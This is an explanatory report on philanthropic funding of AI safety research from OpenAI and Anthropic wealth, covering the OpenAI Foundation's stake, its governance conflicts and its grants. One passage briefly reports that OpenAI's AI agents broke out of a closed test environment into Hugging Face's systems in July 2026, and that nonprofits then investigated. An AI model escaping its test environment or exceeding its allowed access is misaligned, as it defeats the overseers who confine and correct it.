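# Charitable money from AI company wealth: the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and staff, and the independence of the research they fund

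## Who paid for AI safety research before, and the legal forms that hold charitable money

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large AI models, and a good part of their shares belongs to owners who intend to give the proceeds away. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns about a quarter of it. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees plan to give as well. Part of this money will pay for AI safety research, work on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or because people lose control of them. Some of that research involves checking what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so its independence from them matters.

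OpenAI's nonprofit had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and reported about $167 billion at the end of the year, nearly all in shares and rights to shares, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Before that, AI safety research depended largely on gifts from a few rich donors.

### Why markets pay for too little safety research

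A public good, in economics, is something that benefits many people whether or not they pay for it, such as street lighting. Markets supply too little of such goods because each person who benefits can wait for someone else to pay. Suppose that testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour costs $1 million, and that the published results are worth $50,000 to each of a hundred companies, hospitals and government offices. Together they would gain $5 million, but none would buy the test alone.

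In July 2026, for example, some of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called in two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, and three of their researchers worked on its premises for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Rival developers, businesses that use agents and governments can all learn from the findings without paying for them. Redwood could take part because donors already covered its costs. One of them was Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and awarded Redwood $36.6 million that month. Only OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to pay for an investigation, and other people would have had less reason to trust a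 report that OpenAI had paid for.

Safety research in general has the same problem. When a laboratory publishes a better way to catch a model that deceives its operators, competitors can copy the method, and the laboratory that paid for the research gains no lead over them. The same applies to open data, such as the figures that the research group Epoch AI publishes on the computing power behind AI models and on how fast the models improve. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites Epoch's work as an example of work with "little commercial incentive". To charge for the figures, Epoch would have to withhold them from people who do not pay, and much of their value comes from journalists and civil servants being able to use them freely.

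Companies have some reason to pay for safety, since customers avoid a model that misbehaves, but Berger and Oehlsen call the commercial incentives "comparatively weak" in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. The beneficiaries of a public good can also fund it together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did so in 2023 with the AI Safety Fund, to which several charitable donors also contributed, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* records. But the fund started with little more than $10 million, and it now appears to be winding down.

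Governments supply public goods more often than philanthropists do. Their spending on AI safety, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, overtook philanthropic spending around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis on the forum LessWrong. Philanthropic giving has grown severalfold since then, so philanthropy may be ahead again. In an interview that TNW summarised, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended a large role for donors on the grounds that government will not move as fast and the companies should not regulate themselves. He added that the American and British safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

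### The donors before 2025

Private donors began funding this work on some scale around 2015. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI. OpenAI, the most consequential charitable project of the period, also started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It received about $137 million in donations over four years, roughly a third of it from Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Donations could not keep up with the cost of training large models, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making company under the nonprofit's board. Stella Biderman, who leads the small nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, told the Chronicle that funders ask her how they can know she will not also set up a profit-making company.

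The steadiest money came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna started in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and made its first AI safety grants in 2015. Total spending in the field was still only around $9 million in 2017. Nobody knew whether, for example, tighter regulation would lower the risk or raise it by driving development to less careful countries. Open Philanthropy therefore funded academic research, new institutes and the training of young researchers, and backed people who disagreed with one another.

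Berger and Oehlsen give an example of that disagreement, from two groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One group's study found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other group, the think tank RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. This is the funder's own account of its tolerance for disagreement, but the example is fair, because a donor who wanted only alarming results would have had little reason to support RAND.

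The grants later grew quickly. In 2024, Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new researchers, and in 2025 it committed $351 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

Other donors gave much less. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The fund distributed $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The Long-Term Future Fund pooled gifts from many people and gave out $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, typically in grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new groups.

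Several of these donors already had money in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million, in 2021. Moskovitz also took part, as did former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic, both of which also fund safety research. Donors with a stake in an AI company are therefore not new to this field, but the stake now makes up a larger share of the donor's wealth. Moskovitz had a Facebook fortune before Anthropic existed, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owns little besides its interest in OpenAI.

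### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field had another large donor, the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund that February, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and related causes. FTX went bankrupt in November, after Bankman-Fried had misused its customers' deposits. The fund's staff resigned, and groups that had planned around its promises had to find other funding or drop their plans.

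Some grantees then faced claims on money they had already received. US bankruptcy law lets the administrators of a failed firm recover payments the firm made in its last two years, and state laws often reach further back. The administrators must show either that the firm meant to cheat its creditors, or that it was insolvent and got nothing of comparable value in return. A charity gives nothing of comparable value for a gift, so it may have to return the money even if it acted in good faith. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects of the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct donations where they do the most good), agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX companies in 2022.

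Gifts of lawfully earned AI shares are different. An employee who owns her shares outright is giving away her own property, and if she can pay her debts at the time, the gift takes nothing from anyone with a claim on her. That remains true even if the shares become worthless a year later. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a pathogen-detection project at the nonprofit SecureBio and writes about giving, made this point in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, saying that nobody would claw back such donations even if the whole AI industry collapsed. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) This reasoning would not protect a gift from a person or company that was already insolvent.

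It also covers only completed gifts. A research group that hires people because an Anthropic employee has promised it money can still lose that money if the share price falls before the transfer. The group would then be in much the same position as those that were waiting for the Future Fund's next payment.

Bankman-Fried's companies had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. The bankruptcy administrators sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay FTX's creditors.

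### How much donors give now

The most recent count is a list of AI safety funders that Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, updated on 1 November 2026. Its entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly with Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $409m | $1,000m |
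| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with funds of its own | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's fund; Moskovitz joined in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30m | $100m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent grants | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10m | $20m |
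| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that controls OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Six smaller or newer funders | | $7m | $178m |

These numbers are rough. The table counts some dollars twice because one funder gives to another. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure for 2025, the $351 million above, covers a somewhat different set of grants. When a funder publishes no yearly total, Manifund enters a guess in its grants database and labels it as a guess. The table tends to count multi-year grants in the year they were promised, so research groups spend the money later than it suggests. It leaves out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

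A narrower definition gives a much smaller total. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts its forecasting model from $220 million for "strict AI safety" in 2025. If the term includes policy work and training researchers, half a billion dollars is a reasonable baseline for that year. Even that larger figure is less than 0.1% of the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025. Coefficient Giving estimated that donors spent about twenty times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024.

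By Manifund's numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total. In October 2025, still under its old name, it acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and invited other donors to correct its blind spots. It named one, saying it had been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more productive. The Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of that work in the meantime. Good Ventures also preferred not to support some groups, such as some conservative organisations working on AI policy. Many of the groups it did support wanted no donor to provide more than half of their income, so a dollar from someone else could allow Good Ventures to give another dollar.

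Funding may become a little less concentrated. Coefficient's share of the expected 2026 total is about 54%, although its own giving will have more than doubled. Coefficient also now directs some money from other people, which made up over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

### Five legal forms for charitable money

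The legal form that holds the new money affects how freely it can move and how much outsiders can learn about it. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code covers charities, and section 501(c)(4) covers advocacy organisations. A charity is either a public charity, which usually has support from many people or public bodies, or a private foundation, which usually has one source of money. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. Donors can also give through a limited liability company (LLC), which is an ordinary private company.

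| Form | Who controls the money | Required spending | Lobbying | What the public can see | Tax relief for the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Its board | No fixed share | Yes, within limits; may not support candidates | Yearly return with grants and top salaries, but not donors' names | Deduction at market value for shares, up to 30% of income a year (60% for cash) |
| Private foundation | Its board, often the donor's family | About 5% of assets a year | Almost none | Yearly return with every grant and the names of large donors | Deduction up to 20% of income a year for shares (30% for cash); unlisted shares count only at cost |
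| Donor-advised fund | The host charity in law; the donor recommends grants | None for the account | None directly, but it can support charities that lobby | The host's grants, but not which donor stood behind each | Same as for a public charity, at once |
| LLC | The owner | None | Unlimited | Almost nothing | None until the company gives to a charity |
| 501(c)(4) | Its board | None | Unlimited, plus some election work | Yearly return with grants, but not donors' names | No deduction, but no capital gains tax on donated shares |

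The tax rules strongly favor giving shares in an unlisted company to a public charity or a donor-advised fund rather than to a private foundation. If an employee's shares cost her $10,000 some years ago and are now worth $1 million, giving them to a charity or fund of this kind lets her deduct the full $1 million from her taxable income. She can spread the deduction over up to six years if it exceeds the yearly limit. If she gives the shares to a private foundation, she can deduct only $10,000. She owes no capital gains tax in either case. Once the shares trade on a public market, she can normally deduct their full value when giving to a foundation too, though the yearly limit is still lower. Before a listing, a donor-advised fund is therefore the obvious choice for most employees, but the law sets no deadline for money in one to reach a working charity.

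Private foundations face stricter rules because Congress worried that rich families would use them to keep control of companies while avoiding tax. Besides making the 5% payout, a foundation and its insiders may together hold no more than about 20% of a company's voting shares, though the foundation has several years to sell a donated stake that exceeds the limit. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation. If it were, it would probably have to sell part of its stake in OpenAI, and its 5% payout on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion a year, about fifteen times what all the donors in the first table gave to AI safety in 2025.

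Small research groups can find it hard to meet the requirements for public charity status. A group must usually show that at least a third of its support comes from the public, government or other public charities, and gifts from any one private donor count towards that third only up to 2% of the group's total support. The tax authorities can accept as little as a tenth if the group is clearly trying to attract more donors. A group that relies on one family's foundation can still fail the test, so it has a legal reason, as well as a reputational one, to look for other funders.

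The legal forms differ most in their rules on lobbying. A public charity that chooses to have its lobbying measured by spending may spend at most $1 million a year on it, whatever its size. A private foundation pays a penalty tax if it lobbies on legislation, but it can give general support to a public charity that lobbies. Donors who want to influence laws or elections directly give to a 501(c)(4) and forgo the tax deduction. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to one such group, Public First Action, which Transformer reported backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation. Restrictions on charities can also slow ordinary grantmaking. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 partly because its managers had met institutional friction over grants to individuals, to businesses and to work close to policy, according to Manifund.

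An LLC avoids nearly all of these rules. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose one for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015, and it can invest in businesses, lobby and make grants from the same pool of money. Apart from the delayed deduction, the drawback is that the owner can decide at any time not to give the money away, whereas a donor can never take back shares given to a charity or a donor-advised fund.

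The five forms also differ in how easily an outsider could find out that a research group depends on an AI company's owners or staff. A private foundation must publish its grants and the names of its large donors. When an Anthropic employee supports a group through a donor-advised fund, the public record lists a payment from the host charity, which is often a large financial firm's charitable arm with hundreds of thousands of accounts. The employee's name becomes public only if she or the group discloses it.

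## How the OpenAI Foundation got its stake, and who controls it

The OpenAI Foundation is legally the same nonprofit that started OpenAI in 2015. It received its shares in October 2025 in exchange for its earlier rights over the company, after nearly a year of talks between OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

When OpenAI set up its profit-making company in 2019, it capped returns at 100 times the original investment for the earliest investors and at lower multiples for later ones. Any profit above these caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also owned an ordinary share of the company. A 2023 press report put that share at about 2%, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring by lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee.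 The nonprofit's board managed the company and had to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The new company would have run the business by itself, while the nonprofit kept a minority stake and paid for projects in health care, education and science. Press reports put that stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

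State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people those charities exist to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked on it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, but it still planned to abolish the profit caps. In September, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion.

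The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the further the price has risen. Suppose a share cost $1 at the restructuring and the warrant covers 100 shares at $10 each. If the price in 2040 is $20, the Foundation gains $10 per share, or $1,000 in total, which it could take as 50 free shares. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant actually covers.

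Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in all. If the company eventually produced $800 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $16 billion from its old 2%, but would receive $208 billion from its 26%. If the company produced $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $4 trillion under the old rules, but would now receive only $1.3 trillion, plus whatever the warrant adds. The nonprofit therefore gained if OpenAI has ordinary success, but lost in the extreme case that OpenAI had designed the caps for.

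Critics focus mostly on the extreme case. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the claims on OpenAI's future profits and gave up a large part of their value, although he thought the December 2024 plan was far worse. Not For Private Gain thought it unlikely that the shares and warrant matched the expected value of the old rights. However, profits above the caps might have taken decades to arrive, whereas the Foundation can start selling shares now. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, and California relied on OpenAI's information that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit when it gave its consent. OpenAI has never published the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot make their own calculation.

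### What the attorneys general required

The Foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N. While it holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement that binds OpenAI, includes this power and the other main conditions. Delaware imposed nearly the same terms. Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance point by point in September 2026. The right-hand column below is based on that check and one later appointment.

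| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and can remove them | In force |
| Major changes | The Foundation must approve a sale of the company, a change of mission or new shares that vote for directors | No known breach |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | In the company's charter, but critics doubt that practice matches it |
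| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt the release of a model | Its chair testified to two formal delays |
| Separate directors | Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Support | The company provides the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | Terms unpublished; no known staff for oversight |
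| Public reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | None by September 2026; the first was due soon |
| Notice to California | 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of mission, or to weaker Class N rights | Nothing known to have triggered it |

These terms give the Foundation less power than the nonprofit had when its board ran the business, before 2025. The company directors' duty to consider only the mission now covers only safety and security decisions. On other matters, such as prices or lobbying, they may balance the mission against profit. OpenAI has not said publicly how it separates the two kinds of decision, and the contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval is not public.

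The 21-day notice gives California time to act but not the power to veto a change. If Bonta objected to one, he would have to persuade the Foundation's board or go to court. The board can also give up the Class N shares, although that would presumably count as a change of control and so require notice.

### The $167 billion in the tax filing

The OpenAI Foundation held an interest in OpenAI valued at $167 billion on 31 December 2025, according to a tax filing that the New York Times reported on 1 December 2026. The interest consisted of about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to the report quoted by Slashdot.

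If the $140.2 billion was still 26% of the company, the filing implies that all of OpenAI was worth about $539 billion, slightly more than October's $500 billion. The rights, valued at $26.8 billion or about 16% of the total, appear to be the warrant. That value is an estimate of what the chance to receive shares in the future is worth today. The Foundation will receive nothing from the warrant before about 2040, and nothing at all if the share price falls short. The $140.2 billion is therefore a better starting figure for estimating what the Foundation could spend in the next few years.

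OpenAI's value has more than doubled since that date, while the Foundation's percentage has fallen. When a company sells new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of the $122 billion went to new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth $190 billion, as Not For Private Gain calculated.

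OpenAI's latest valuation comes from a funding round that had not closed by the start of December. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the first part of the round in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI had hoped in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected, and it now seeks no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

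| Date | Value of OpenAI | Foundation's part | Value of its shares, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | about $500bn | 26% | about $130bn |
| 31 December 2025 | about $539bn (implied) | 26% | $140.2bn |
| March 2026 | $852bn | about 22.3% | about $190bn |
| November–December 2026 | $1.25tn | about 22% | about $275bn |

The last row assumes that OpenAI issued no other large blocks of shares, for example to staff. Its valuation is also based on the $11 billion raised by November, which bought less than 1% of the company. The Foundation could not sell its 22% at the same price. Each $100 billion change in OpenAI's valuation changes the value of the Foundation's shares by about $22 billion, roughly forty times what donors gave to AI safety in 2025.

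The Foundation's stake could shrink further, because OpenAI has reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. If OpenAI issued new shares for this, every owner's stake would shrink by about a twentieth. If the shares came from the Foundation alone, it would lose more than $60 billion. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to rule that out.

### Turning shares into grants

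A research group needs money for salaries and computers, so the Foundation has to turn shares into cash. It can sell them privately to investors, either in a separate deal or during a funding round. If OpenAI allows it, the Foundation can also take part in a tender offer, an organised sale in which shareholders in a private company sell some of their shares to investors. As a charity, it owes no capital gains tax when it sells. It can also borrow against its shares.

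A stock market listing would make it much easier for the Foundation to sell shares, because it could sell small amounts on any trading day. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had ruled out a listing in 2026. The company now expects one in the first half of 2027. Insiders usually have to wait about six months after a listing to sell. If that applies to the Foundation, it could not sell on the open market before the second half of 2027.

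The OpenAI Foundation had $14 million in cash at the start of 2025. Over the eight months to December 2026, it paid out several hundred million dollars in grants, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The rest must have come from share sales, loans, gifts or the company itself.

The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares, so it could in principle sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's whole board.

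The Foundation would lose some protection, however, because the other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, its original 26% stake meant that removing a director took about 90% of the other votes. At 22% the figure is about 85%, and if the Foundation sold everything it would be 67%. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacements. A listing could affect its control more, because OpenAI might rearrange its share classes beforehand. The Foundation would have to approve any change that weakened Class N, and California would get its 21 days' notice.

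### A public charity with no minimum payout

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so it is not bound by the 5% payout rule for private foundations. Its name has misled people, and after the restructuring some commentators thought that OpenAI's nonprofit had become a private foundation. For 2024 it filed the ordinary Form 990, not the Form 990-PF that private foundations file. That return covers a year before the restructuring, although the nonprofit filed it afterwards, under its new name. Ellen Aprill explains why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a paper from UCLA's law school. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also describes it as a public charity, and the New York Times, reporting on the filing for 2025, wrote that it is "not private".

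A sudden increase in wealth does not necessarily change a charity's status. The usual test is based on the sources of its gifts and income over five years and excludes capital gains, so a rise in OpenAI's share price does not count against the Foundation.

If the 5% rule did apply, the Foundation would have to pay out $8.35 billion a year on assets of $167 billion. Leaving out the warrant would reduce this to about $7 billion, and using the $275 billion estimate for the shares would raise it to almost $14 billion. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) said that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, which is 0.6% of $167 billion. No tax rule requires even this much, although the directors have a legal duty to use the Foundation's assets for its mission.

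There is a practical argument for starting slowly. To raise $8.35 billion in cash this year, the Foundation would have had to find buyers for shares worth two-fifths of the $20 billion that OpenAI itself is struggling to raise. The shares it kept have also roughly doubled in price since the restructuring. Not For Private Gain replies that OpenAI's leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) very soon. Altman said in August that by the end of the year the company would have a system he would call AGI. If they are right, grants meant to prepare society for AGI are worth more now than in ten years.

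Public charity status also lets the Foundation keep control of OpenAI. The 20% limit on a private foundation's voting shares is normally measured by the power to elect directors, and the Class N shares carry all of that power. If the Foundation were a private foundation, it would probably have to give up control of the company and sell some of its ordinary shares. People who want the 5% payout rule to apply would therefore need to change the law on payouts without applying the limit on holdings, or accept that OpenAI's shareholders would choose the company's board.

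### Whether the Foundation can act independently

The Foundation legally controls OpenAI, but nearly the same people run both organisations. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The Foundation had eleven directors after Christiano's appointment in September 2026.

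| Foundation director | On the company's board? | Business ties listed by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30bn AI data-centre fund |
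| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None |
| Zico Kolter, chair of the safety committee | No, observer only | None |
| Paul Christiano | No, observer only | Joined after the list appeared |

All nine members of the company's board also sit on the Foundation's board, which has eleven directors. If the Foundation considered dismissing the company's directors, most of the people voting would be deciding about their own seats. Six of the nine also have business interests connected with OpenAI. OpenAI counts every director except Altman as independent, and the company's board judges whether an outside tie compromises a director's independence.

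OpenAI keeps the overlap "to avoid fragmented governance" and so that the mission and the business advance together. A board of outsiders might know too little about the company to supervise it, and two boards in open conflict could leave it unable to act. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dismissal counts against Weissman's claim, since the board did try to impose its judgement. Altman's return also shows how hard it is for a nonprofit to use its legal powers against a company's staff and investors.

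The attorneys general accepted the overlap and tried to limit its effects. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, although the company's own compliance chief helps provide it. The chair of the safety committee may not sit on the company's board. Jennings has also said she is willing to go to court.

OpenAI met Delaware's condition on the number of separate directors about a month before the deadline. California's agreement calls for one "current" director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read strictly, that means someone who was a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. Even so, his appointment probably does more for independence than moving an existing director would have. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI follow human interests, and has advised the US government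 on testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". But he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he is not a complete outsider.

There is some evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. He said the company had not resisted. The public does not know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted, but this is better evidence than Weissman had in 2025.

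The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is evidence to the contrary. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests in June and decided they did not need to stop it. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

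The Foundation's wealth also creates a conflict of interest. If a decision to hold back a model lowered OpenAI's value by 4%, the Foundation's shares would lose about $11 billion, far more than it has ever granted. The warrant strengthens the Foundation's incentive to favor fast growth, because it pays nothing unless the share price passes ten times its 2025 level. At the present number of shares, that price would value OpenAI at about $6 trillion.

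In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) presents the link between the company's fortunes and the charity's as an advantage, because the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the Foundation can spend on its philanthropic work. When directors make safety decisions, the attorneys general's terms bar them from considering stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation is itself a stockholder, so directors may not weigh its gains either, which makes the terms stricter than critics sometimes acknowledge. But nobody can easily check whether directors disregard the Foundation's $275 billion stake.

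No such rule covers the Foundation's decisions about when to sell shares. Steady sales would make it less dependent on OpenAI, and the Class N shares would let it keep nearly all of its control. But large sales would compete with the company's own fundraising for investors' money, and nine of the eleven people who would decide on the sales are also responsible for the company's finances.

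## What the OpenAI Foundation has funded so far

The OpenAI Foundation approved about $1 billion in grants between April and early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars. Most of the money it has announced is for health. About a quarter is for "AI resilience", the Foundation's name for its work to reduce the risks of AI. In 2024, when the nonprofit had little money, most of its grants went to AI safety research.

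### From pledge to payment

A funder usually pledges a total, and its board then approves particular grants. The funder awards these grants to named groups and then pays the money, often in instalments over several years.

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All grants that year | $7.6m | Paid |
| October 2025 | Curing diseases and AI resilience, with no deadline | $25bn | Pledged |
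| December 2025 | People-First AI Fund, 208 community groups | $40.5m | Awarded |
| 2025, whole year | All grants, to more than 200 groups | about $41m | Paid |
| March 2026 | All programmes, within a year | at least $1bn | Pledged |
| April 2026 | Life sciences, beginning with Alzheimer's disease | $100m | Awarded |
| Spring 2026 | People-First AI Fund, remaining grants | $9.5m | Awarded |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | more than $130m | Nearly final, no recipients named |
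| August 2026 | Common Health Coalition | $100m | Awarded |
| September 2026 | Public Data for Health | more than $125m | Awarded |
| October 2026 | People-First AI Fund, 163 groups | $50m | Awarded |
| October 2026 | Partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50m in all | Pledged |
| April to early December 2026 | All programmes | about $1bn | Approved |
| April to early December 2026 | All programmes | several hundred million dollars | Paid |

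The rows overlap because the March pledge includes the first spending from the $25 billion, and the $1 billion in approvals presumably includes most of the awards made in 2026. The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from tax returns, with the 2025 figure taken from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A charity may record a grant on its return in the year it promises the money, so some of this money may have reached the recipients later.

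The $25 billion pledge is the largest and the least definite. In December 2025, the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. At $1 billion a year, that would take 25 years. The March 2026 pledge has a deadline, but its wording is imprecise. Taylor wrote that the Foundation expected to "invest" the money, whereas *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026) reported a pledge to "grant out" $1 billion. "Invest" could also cover purchases, such as computing power for grantees.

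By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion over the previous eight months, according to 凤凰网's summary of a New York Times report. Those eight months began around April, just after the pledge. On 20 August the Foundation wrote only that it was "well on our way" to the goal, so it seems to have reached it in the autumn, some months before the deadline. It had paid out only "several hundred million" dollars of the approved money. If that means $300 million to $700 million, a further $300 million to $700 million was still unpaid.

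Part of this gap is normal for multi-year grants, but a staff shortage probably adds to it. The OpenAI Foundation's 2024 tax return lists one employee. In March 2026 Taylor announced a finance chief, a director of operations and the heads of three programmes, and said the board was looking for an executive director. That summer the Foundation advertised for a *Head of Grant Operations* to set up its grant procedures, keep its register of grants and track payments. On 25 November it still listed 14 vacancies, including one for a director of grant operations.

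### Health and scientific data

Jacob Trefethen runs Life Sciences and Curing Diseases, the programme with the most announced grants. He came from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants. His first project, AI for Alzheimer's, started in April 2026 with the $100 million listed in the table. It works with research institutions to trace how the disease develops, find measurable signs of it that doctors and clinical trials can use, and match patients to treatments, sometimes using drugs that regulators have already approved for other conditions. The programme also plans to work on other diseases that kill or disable many people but attract little funding.

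The second project, Public Data for Health, pays universities and nonprofits to create or preserve datasets that any researcher can use. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) write in *Public Data for Health* that some valuable datasets may never exist "because no individual institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them", which is the usual argument for funding a public good.

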